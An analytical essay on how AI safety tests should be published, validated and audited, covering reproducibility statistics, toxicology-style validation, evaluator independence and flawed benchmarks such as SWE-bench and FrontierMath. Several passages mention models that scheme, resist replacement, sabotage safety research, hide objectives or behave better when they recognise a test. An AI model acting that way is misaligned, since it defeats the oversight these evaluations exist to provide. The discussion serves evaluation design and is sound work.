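The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If each set instead consisted of 50 templates with ten nearly identical versions of each, and the model always passed or failed all ten together, each set would contain only as much information as 50 tasks. The standard error would rise to about 7 points, and luck would become a plausible explanation. Small sets cause the same problem. With 25 public tasks and 55 withheld ones, each marked pass or fail, the standard error would be about 8 points.

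Even with 500 independent tasks in each set, the gap proves only that the model does better on the published tasks, not that the developer trained on them, because they may be easier. The body can largely rule this out by writing all 1,000 tasks first and then dividing them at random. If it didn't do that, it can test an older model, finished before the tasks came out. If that model also does ten points better on the published set, those tasks are probably easier. If it does equally well on both sets, exposure or tuning becomes the more likely explanation. The scores can't show whether any exposure was deliberate.

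The 80 per cent may also overstate the model's true ability, because some of the withheld tasks may have leaked, or the developer may have trained on imitations that resemble both sets. Similar scores on the two sets therefore don't rule out either problem. ARC Prize regards a narrowing gap as a possible sign that its semi-private set is becoming exposed.

A gap between public and withheld scores is hard to interpret when nobody is sure which set is harder, as ARC Prize's statements about ARC-AGI-3 show. In April 2026, it described the public games as "materially easier" than the withheld ones, but in its later testing policy, it called them harder than the semi-private set. Under that policy, it accepts new scores from outside entrants only if their public and semi-private results differ by no more than 15 points. The limit is 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are closer in difficulty.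 GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the April description better, since it scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent officially, but one model's results aren't enough to establish which set is harder.

Outsiders can't check withheld tasks. Random division also helps here, because the published half is a fair sample of the whole. If outsiders find mistakes in 25 of the 500 published tasks, about 5 per cent of the withheld tasks probably contain mistakes too. ARC Prize instead deliberately made its withheld games unlike the public ones. This makes tuning harder, but it also means that outsiders can learn little from the public games about the quality of the withheld ones. For a safety standard, random division seems the better default, because people who rely on the result need some assurance that the withheld tasks are sound. A body that worries about imitation tasks could add a smaller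 set of unfamiliar ones.

### Vetted reviewers, new tasks and published methods

Random division doesn't help when every task is too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose sealed review for such cases. They wrote their plan for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but it could also work for standards. Authors would publish everything unless publication created a real risk. In that case they would show the material in confidence to a panel of five to seven academics and staff of government AI institutes, or to a single expert if it was less sensitive. Panel members would serve for three years and step aside if they had worked with the developer in the previous five years. A log would record who had seen which material, and the panel would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate.

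Some material may be too sensitive to show even to a panel. Researchers who rely on it would then have to weaken their claim. They could mention the result as background, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. A standards body could usefully copy this rule. A company could still use a secret test in its own research, but the result would not count as evidence for a release under the standard.

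The paper describes several weaknesses of sealed review. Few people have the necessary expertise, and some of them have ties to the companies whose work they would review. Panels can leak, and they are slow. The proposed pilot would cover at most five papers per conference cycle. That limit would matter less for a standard, because one review of a test could support every result obtained with it until the next edition. The public would still have to rely on the panel's account of what it saw, which is much weaker than being able to look for themselves but better than having only the developer's account.

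Bodies can also replace tasks regularly. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year, partly because the withheld tasks gradually become exposed. But scores can rise sharply in less than a year. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its release in spring 2026 was 0.5 per cent, and by September Astra had reached 62.7 per cent even on the less favourable harness. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 benchmarks in which 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old no longer separated the best models well, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old.

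Replacing tasks also has drawbacks. Somebody has to check every new batch, and scores from different editions can't be compared unless testers run both editions on some of the same models. Somebody also has to decide when a test has expired. Li and colleagues note that the field has no established norms for retiring or revising benchmarks, so people go on citing them long after conditions have changed. One advantage of a fixed schedule is that a body could publish the old tasks when it retires them, unless they were hazardous. Outsiders could then check past release decisions, although too late to prevent a bad one.

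The remaining option is to publish the method but not the tasks. A body could describe how many tasks there are, how experts wrote them, what topics they cover and how often two human graders agreed. It could add harmless tasks of the same form as examples. Other teams could then write their own tasks by the same method and see whether they got similar scores. Similar scores would be good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one team's choice of questions. But if the scores differed, outsiders couldn't tell whether the hidden tasks were faulty.

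All three objections are about tasks, answers and detailed grading instructions, so they give a body little reason to withhold the text, the settings, the general scoring formula or, in most cases, the harness. One exception is a harness that makes a model much better at hacking, because it is itself an attack tool and belongs in sealed review.

### Standards that people must pay to read

Many formal standards organisations charge even for the text of their standards, which helps to pay for their work. Anyone who pays the fee can still read the standard, and the fee is small next to the cost of some AI tests. The Astra run that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000. But a charity or journalist may need to buy a dozen standards just to find out which one matters. The case for free access is also much stronger when a standard has legal force.

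The EU's Court of Justice considered that situation in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P). The case concerned harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. If a product follows one, the authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. In 2018, two nonprofits asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that support EU rules on toys and chemicals (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right to documents held by EU institutions. The Commission refused on copyright grounds, and the General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

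On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. The Court's central reasoning was that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the principles of the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance create an overriding public interest in disclosing them (IPPT, *Toy safety standards part of EU law*, 2024).

Morrison Foerster, a law firm that represented the nonprofits, described the judgment as a "full reset" of the European system. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), published the same day as the judgment, stressed that harmonised standards remain under copyright. CEN and CENELEC are two of the official European standards organisations, so they had revenue to protect, but their narrower reading is closer to what the Court decided. The Court required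 the Commission to disclose the requested documents but did not order standards organisations to put their catalogues online for free.

The next dispute was about international standards that belong to ISO and the IEC. In September 2024, the Commission granted requests for access to some of them, and in December the two organisations asked the General Court to annul that decision. According to the Official Journal notice, *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them and that it never assessed whether there is an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones. The distinction matters for AI because European organisations often adopt ISO and IEC texts as their own, and the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 42, writes standards on AI.

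If a harmonised standard for AI evaluation supported the EU AI Act, the reasoning in the March 2024 judgment would probably entitle anyone to request the text from the Commission. That right might not extend to a test harness on a company's servers or a set of withheld tasks, because it covers only documents that an EU institution holds. A citizen could therefore read the whole standard for free but still be unable to run the test.

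## Independent validation: how to check that a test works

Someone who can read a standard and run its test may still not know whether the test works. Under the third proposed condition, independent validation, outsiders must check this by experiment before anyone relies on the results. This is the most demanding of the three conditions because it requires several teams, access to several models and a lot of time.

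### Model tests, audits and validation

People often use the same words for testing a model, auditing a company and validating a test. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying AI systems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models by having each one play a research assistant at an AI company, in a simulation, to see whether it would sabotage safety research. An audit looks at what a company's staff do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) mentions two things an outsider might check: whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Validation examines the test itself, and validators run the test on models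 only to see how well it works.

Outside checks of any kind seem to be rare in this field. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, and Navaie calls the study a pilot. Still, if the papers are typical, the share of alignment papers that cite such a check is unlikely to be above 28 per cent.

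### Does the test measure the right property?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. No single experiment can establish it, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts two of these to AI from a framework that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation between a test's scores and scores on other tests of the same property. Discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation between the test's scores and scores on tests of different properties.

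The invented test from the earlier sections, made up of 400 requests for help making a poisonous gas, is supposed to measure willingness to help. To get convergent evidence, validators could run it on 20 models, run another team's test of willingness to help with explosives on the same models, and see whether the two tests rank the models in a similar order. For discriminant evidence, they could also give the models an ordinary chemistry exam. A model that knows little chemistry can't write a usable answer even if it tries, so the test scores it as safe. If the models that did worst on the exam looked safest on the test, the test would mostly be measuring ignorance, and the next version of a "safe" model might be dangerous if it knew more chemistry.

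Two tests can also agree because they share a method. If both use multiple-choice questions, or the same AI model as grader, some of the agreement may come from that shared method. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between existing benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Convergent evidence is therefore much stronger when it comes from a test that another team built differently.

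Desai and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties in applying this to AI. First, benchmark developers often describe what they are measuring so loosely that a low correlation is hard to interpret. One of the tests may be faulty, or the two teams may reasonably mean different things by "refusal". Second, hardly anyone has validated the existing benchmarks, so a new test's results may differ from an old one's because the old test is wrong. They propose comparing each benchmark with all the others meant to measure the same thing. This reduces the effect of one bad comparison, but it doesn't help if most of the benchmarks share a flaw.

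Some properties have parts that can vary separately. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up five such signs and is still useful. A standards body should therefore say what its test is meant to measure, and what parts that property has, before validators begin. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away a disappointing correlation afterwards by saying that the property has separate parts.

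Construct validity also depends on having something to compare the behaviour with. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a July 2025 report from the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users, for lacking hypotheses or control conditions. Suppose a model deletes a file in 10 per cent of runs after reading that a newer model will replace it. This suggests resistance only if the model deletes the file less often when nobody mentions a replacement, because an equal rate would mean the test had measured carelessness.

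### Reliability and behaviour in use

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results when the same team repeats it. A common measure of this is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored rather than from changes between runs. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies it to an AI grader by running the grader five times and treating each run as a separate human marker. A validator could do the same with the automatic grader in a safety test.

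Reliability depends on which models the team compares. Suppose scores from repeated runs on one model have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 98 per cent of the variation in measured scores reflects real differences between models. If the true scores also have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because the models are very similar, half of it does. A test can therefore separate weak models from strong ones very well but be nearly useless for choosing between the best two.

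Showing that a test predicts what a model will do in use is much harder. For common behaviour, validators could compare test scores with records of real conversations, though companies hold those records. For rare and disastrous behaviour, nobody can wait for the records to accumulate. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both this "evaluation awareness" and deception could look harmless in testing and then act differently after release. Souly and colleagues concede that their sabotage test might miss a model that misbehaves only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it. So for many safety tests, validators can say only that nobody has measured behaviour in use yet. A standard should include that statement, because readers will otherwise assume that a validated test predicts such behaviour.

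### A study between laboratories

Reproducibility, the agreement between different teams that run the same test on the same system, is easier to measure. Other sciences have a routine for it in ISO 5725, a series of standards on the accuracy of measurement methods. In the basic design, which ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) covers, several laboratories measure the same sample several times each. Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, give the statistical model:

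Y_ij = μ + L_i + E_ij

The result of run j by team i is the general mean μ, plus an offset L_i that affects all of that team's runs, plus a random error E_ij that affects only one run. The variance of the random errors is the repeatability variance, s_r². The variance of the teams' offsets is the between-laboratory variance, s_L². A single result from a team picked at random contains both, so the reproducibility variance is their sum:

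s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Suppose a standard measures failure rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Three teams each run the test five times on the same model. Their mean failure rates are 12, 15 and 18 per cent, and each team's five runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so the within-team variance, s_r², is 2.25.

The three means are 3 points below the overall mean, equal to it and 3 points above it, so their variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/2 = 9. Some of this is luck, because even teams that worked in exactly the same way would get slightly different averages. An average of five runs has a random variance of 2.25/5 = 0.45. Subtracting it leaves the part that comes from real differences between the teams:

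s_L² = 9 − 0.45 = 8.55

s_R² = 8.55 + 2.25 = 10.8, so s_R ≈ 3.3 points

ISO multiplies the standard deviation by 2.8 to find how far apart two results can be by chance. The difference between two results has a standard deviation √2 times that of one result, and 95 per cent of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations. Multiplying 1.96 by √2 gives about 2.77, which the standard rounds up to give non-statisticians a simple rule. *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical reprint of part 6 of the series, gives this reasoning. Two runs by one team can therefore differ by 2.8 × 1.5 = 4.2 points without any real difference, and single runs by two different teams can differ by 2.8 × 3.3, or about 9 points. If one laboratory reports 11 per cent for one company's model and another reports 19 per cent for a rival's,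 the two models may be equally safe.

Almost four-fifths of the variance in this example comes from differences between teams. More runs by the same team would do little to reduce those differences, but clearer instructions might, for example by specifying the harness and the grader. If they cut the standard deviation between teams from 2.9 points to 1, chance would account for a gap of no more than about 5 points between two teams' results.

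Three teams can reveal a problem but are too few to measure it well. The estimate of 8.55 has a standard error of about 6.4, using Takeshita and colleagues' formula. A rough 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation between teams runs from 1.4 to 19 points. Takeshita and colleagues also warn that the usual methods work less well when samples are very small or differences between laboratories dominate, and this example has both problems. The ISO standard has an annex on how many laboratories a study needs.

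Timing is another difficulty. According to ISO (2019), the previous edition of the same document, the basic method is for procedures that are already standardised and in regular use in several laboratories. A body that wanted to run the study before adopting a test would have to give a draft to several teams and let them practise. Otherwise the study would partly measure how quickly each team learned the test.

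The nearest equivalents in AI are three joint exercises that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science held between November 2024 and July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the last one, on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led the work on hacking. The participants wanted to learn about methods more than about the models, so in the Singapore-led work they also measured how often AI graders disagreed with human ones. This resembles validation, although institutes that lead an exercise are also examining their own work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which analyses the role of every member institute in the three exercises, found no later published exercise.

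Researchers can also compare results that different teams have already published. Desai and colleagues checked their rankings of models against those of HELM, a large benchmark study from Stanford, on 14 benchmarks. The average correlation was fairly strong on ten of them, at 0.74, but only 0.25 on the other four, probably because the teams had set up their prompts differently and the scoring rule accepted only answers in an exact format. This fits the worked example, where the way a team runs a test matters more than luck. But the averages are very rough, because only three models appeared in both studies and a rank correlation between three models without ties can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

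### What the spread does to a pass mark

Suppose the standard in the example lets a company release a model if its failure rate is no higher than 15 per cent. The average over all three teams is exactly 15. If the company hires the team with the mean of 12, the model will pass a single run about 98 times in 100, compared with about 2 times in 100 for the team with the mean of 18. The result depends almost entirely on who runs the test, and a company that knows the teams' records can choose the lenient one without any dishonesty on the team's part.

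ISO 5725 also has a rule for comparing results with a fixed value such as a pass mark. Applied to the example, it gives these margins:

| Evidence | Distance from 15% needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|
| One team, one run | 6.5 points |
| One team, five runs | 5.9 points |
| Three teams, five runs each | 3.4 points |

So a single result anywhere between 8.5 and 21.5 per cent is consistent with a true rate of 15 per cent. Running the test four more times barely narrows this range, but adding two more teams almost halves it.

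One response is to keep the limit at 15 per cent and require a result far enough below it to rule out chance. For a single run, that would mean 8.5 per cent or less. This protects the public, but a good model with a true failure rate of 11 per cent would fail the test nearly four times out of five. Averaging results from three teams would raise the threshold to 11.6 per cent, and the same model would pass a little more than 60 per cent of the time. It is better to reduce the differences between teams before setting a pass mark, which requires measuring them first.

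All of these calculations measure precision. If the three teams used the same faulty grader, they could agree perfectly on a wrong figure. ISO 5725 defines a separate property, "trueness", as the closeness of the average result to the true or accepted value. AI safety rarely has an accepted value to compare against, so a study between laboratories can't replace the evidence on construct validity.

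### How toxicology validates its tests

Toxicologists have faced the same problem for decades. Regulators rely partly on laboratory tests to decide whether a chemical can be sold, and they want evidence that a new test works before they accept its results. The main international guide is Guidance Document 34, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2005. It describes validation as establishing that a test is reliable and relevant for a particular purpose. The purpose matters because a test that works for industrial chemicals may not work for medicines.

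Validation usually starts with the test's developers writing a detailed protocol and explaining why the result should be relevant to the harm in question. A few laboratories then try the protocol, and the developers fix the steps that people misread. In the formal study, several laboratories test the same set of reference chemicals, whose effects are already known from other evidence. The laboratories preferably receive the chemicals under code numbers, so that nobody running the test knows which result to expect. Independent experts then review all the data, and regulators decide whether to accept the test.

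In the United States, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) conducts the review. It brings together federal agencies that use or regulate chemicals, and looks mainly at tests that replace animals, use fewer of them or cause less suffering. ICCVAM appoints outside panels, publishes their findings and makes recommendations. Under a law passed in 2000, each agency has 180 days to reply.

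The first test ICCVAM reviewed was the local lymph node assay, which shows whether a chemical can cause skin allergies. Researchers put the chemical on a mouse's ears and measure how fast cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. The assay dates from the 1980s and went through roughly a decade of development and studies across laboratories before an ICCVAM panel reviewed it in 1998. ICCVAM recommended it in 1999, and the OECD adopted it as an international test guideline in 2002, about four years after the panel's review.

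ICCVAM's analysis shows why validators need more than one comparison. The assay agreed with the older guinea-pig tests on nearly nine in ten chemicals, but the assay and the guinea-pig tests each agreed with the human evidence only about 72 per cent of the time. A validator who had compared the assay only with the older tests would have greatly overestimated how well it predicted allergies in people. ICCVAM still recommended the assay because it did as well as the accepted method and was easier on the animals. The validation also gave regulators a rough error rate to work with.

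For AI, the equivalent of a reference chemical would be a model whose behaviour is already known. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. Validators could try a safety test on several such models, mixed with ordinary ones under code names, and count how often it gave the right answer. This method could overstate how well a test works, because a fault planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that developed during normal training.

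Validating an AI test could take much less time than validating a toxicology test, because it doesn't require breeding mice and a run may take hours. Recruiting teams, settling the protocol and reviewing the results would take most of the time. Guidance Document 34 also allows two shortcuts that would be useful for AI tests, which change often. Validators can reanalyse good existing data, and a test that closely resembles a validated one can go through a smaller study against a common set of reference chemicals.

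### Who counts as independent

Independence has several parts, and a group can have some without the others. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has the fullest recent list. AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published this open letter about embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside AI companies, on 18 September, and more than 100 people have signed it. Many signatories run or work for organisations that do this work, so they have an interest in better access and steadier funding, but the conditions would also restrict their own business.

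The letter says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators. Evaluators should have no other significant business with those companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They should have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They should be free to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited process in which the company may request redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees. The letter also says that companies should use several evaluation organisations and not retaliate, for instance through the courts, for unflattering findings.

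The letter doesn't rule out an ordinary fee from the company. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, think direct payment is itself a danger, because a small assessor can come to rely on one client. They also see a danger in assessors holding shares in the company or hoping for a job there later. They propose that companies pay about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At the spending levels of the time, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Assessors would also need formal accreditation and could work with the same company only for a set period.

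The conditions on ownership, funding and editorial control also make sense for validating a test, but the letter is about independence from AI companies. Validators must also be independent of whoever wrote the test, which may be a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. A professor with no ties to any company still has a reputation at stake in her own benchmark, so she shouldn't certify it herself.

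The call for several organisations matters even more in validation, because one team can't measure the differences between teams. The call for freedom to publish applies almost unchanged. The most likely reason for redaction would be hazardous tasks, which a body could handle through the sealed review described in the previous section. A common fund could also pay for validation.

Validators need full access to the test and ordinary access to a range of models. They mostly don't need an employee's access to a company, which makes their job easier to arrange. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of its chief executive's promise of employee-level access. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes evaluators as subordinates who depend on access to the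 developers' models. Validators could do much of their work on models that anyone can download, and no company could cut them off from those.

There are two exceptions. Validators may need to read a model's private reasoning to check whether it recognises a test. Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Validators also need records from real use to check whether a test predicts behaviour in use. Something like the letter's condition on access would have to apply for both checks.

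### The shortage of people without ties

One objection is that hardly anyone who understands the newest models well enough to validate a test is free of ties to the companies that make them. Developers employ many of the leading researchers and fund a good deal of university work. Among Desai and colleagues, for example, several work at Microsoft and others have funding from Microsoft, Google or OpenAI. If any such tie disqualified a validator, the field would lose one of its most careful studies of whether benchmarks work.

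The objection holds for a few areas, such as tests for sabotage inside an AI company, where AI companies have most of the relevant experience. It is less convincing for validation in general, because much of the work needs other skills. A statistician can design the study that compares results between laboratories, a psychologist who builds questionnaires can examine whether the test measures what it is meant to measure, and a chemist can judge whether an answer about poisonous gas is usable. Many people in these professions have never worked for an AI developer.

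A person's role in the study also matters. In toxicology, industry scientists can take part in validation. The scientists who submitted the lymph node assay to ICCVAM worked for Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Zeneca, all of which sold products that needed such tests. They supplied the data and the expertise, and a separate panel judged whether the test was good enough. An AI standards body could divide the work in the same way. People with a stake in the result could explain the test and even run it, while people without one choose the reference models, hold the code names and write the conclusion.

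Open data reduces the problem further. Desai and colleagues released the models' outputs and scores, so a sceptical reader can redo the analysis instead of wondering about their funding. If the tasks are too dangerous to release and every expert has some connection to a developer, a standards body may have to accept validators with ties, preferably to competing companies. The body should then disclose those ties in the standard, because a hospital or regulator might reasonably give such a test less weight.

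## What later checks have found in AI evaluations already in use

Few AI evaluations go through anything like toxicology's validation before people start to use them. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a 2025 review in which Andrew Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmark articles and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Researchers and companies have re-examined several well-known tests after release and found serious faults. People tend to audit a test when its results look odd, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common such faults are.

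The most detailed audits cover tests of coding, mathematics and long tasks. These tests measure capability, but their results also inform safety decisions. OpenAI, for example, tracks coding progress under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A test that marks correct work as wrong can make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

Nobody can rerun these cases with public comment, published tools or independent validation in place, so any judgement about which of these would have exposed a fault before adoption is an inference.

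### Coding tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can change code to resolve a real problem reported in an open-source software project. The model succeeds if its code passes automatic tests taken from the human programmer's original change. Many of the tasks were unclear or unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers assessing each task independently. The 500 tasks kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified, and developers regularly quoted their scores on it when announcing new models.

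By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious faults in at least 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent. The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that required details missing from the task description. One task required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never suggested. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One such task was based on a programmer's fix for three bugs, and it described only one of them but tested all three.

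OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so the figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16 per cent of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't check may include more. If a model can't solve those 82 honestly, its score can't go much above 84 per cent. The leading models were therefore much closer to the highest achievable score than they appeared to be.

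OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them its private reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced an option the tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The exercise does not show how much having seen the tasks raised the models' scores.

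Independent validation would probably have been the best way to find the unfair tests. Validators could have asked programmers who had never seen the original fix to write solutions from the description alone, then counted how many correct solutions the tests rejected. Commenters might have raised the general concern that a test written for one programmer's change doesn't define a correct solution. Published tools helped because anyone could compare a description with its tests, but publication also made it possible for models to learn the answers. None of the three conditions would have revealed that exposure before adoption, because much of it presumably happened afterwards.

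### The recommended replacement

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the company Scale AI that has harder tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, added the benchmark to a public dashboard, partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

A day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the new benchmark. A reader later commented that they had audited the whole set and found between 15 and 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, because the descriptions were ambiguous or the tests too narrow. The reader had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

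In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, about five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a check of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code examined each of these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

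OpenAI's counts include tasks whose tests were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. This was the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4 per cent according to the engineers. Without those tasks, the two counts fall to about 23 and 25 per cent, close to the top of the LessWrong reader's range. The reader gave few details, but the rough agreement makes it less likely that OpenAI invented or greatly exaggerated the problem.

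If nearly a quarter of the tasks were unsolvable, no model should have passed much more than 77 per cent, yet the best models had reached 80.3 per cent. Either some of the "broken" tasks were merely hard, or models were passing them for the wrong reasons. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

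Because the tools were published, someone with no official role could audit the whole test. But the maintainers had no duty to answer objections. Public comment would probably have exposed the fault if they had asked for objections before release and replied to each one. OpenAI could also have caught it. The company checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination before recommending it but audited the quality of the tasks only afterwards, even though poor tasks had been half of its complaint about the old benchmark.

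### Errors in secret mathematics problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark and keeps nearly all of the problems private. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right.

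Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark in June, after human reviewers had checked the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Of the 50 hardest problems, 19 needed correction or removal.

A vendor's blog post, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly unchanged, as one would expect if the wrong answer keys lowered every model's score alike. The errors may therefore have mattered little to people who only wanted to know which model was best, but they would matter much more to a company that compares scores with a fixed limit. If a third of the answer keys were wrong, a model able to solve 60 per cent of the problems would score only about 40 per cent. On a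 test of a dangerous skill with a limit of 50 per cent, that model could pass even though its true ability exceeded the limit.

Public comment would probably have missed these errors, because Epoch AI has published only 12 problems. If it had picked 12 at random from the original set, about five would have contained errors, and the chance that all 12 were sound would have been about 1 in 800. Even a small random sample could therefore have revealed the errors, provided that mathematicians were willing to spend the hours or days needed to solve the problems.

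Independent validators with confidential access would have been more reliable, but only if they solved the problems themselves. Experts had already vetted the problems, and someone who reads a plausible solution may repeat its mistake. Checking every problem may also have been impractical when the benchmark was new. OpenAI argues that faults are now easier to find because better models can inspect prompts, tests and answers in much more depth.

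### Mistakes in METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons, its estimates of how long a task each model can complete, had a fault in the statistics, not in the tasks. METR runs each model on about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that a person takes time t to complete. The 50 per cent horizon is h, because p equals one half when t equals h. The number β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

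METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the procedure for fitting curves of success rate against task length penalised large values of the slope β, which made the curves too shallow. The strongest models pass most of METR's tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to show where their success rate drops to half. A shallower curve reaches that point at a longer task length. When METR removed the penalty's effect in March 2026, the 50 per cent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

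METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, they gave very different answers:

| Analysis | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
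| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model a better record on easy tasks surprisingly lowers its horizon by about a quarter. A few failures on tasks that should be trivial make the whole curve shallower, and removing them makes it steeper. METR also found that a version with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it. That version gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

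The adjustment for human times is very uncertain, as METR stresses. The adjustment matters because many of those times are guesses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The drop on private tasks comes mostly from a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

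METR had published wide confidence intervals, often a factor of two in each direction, and most of the alternative results fall inside them. The correction therefore didn't overturn anything METR had claimed with confidence. The problem arises when people quote the single figure without its interval. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original authors, says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

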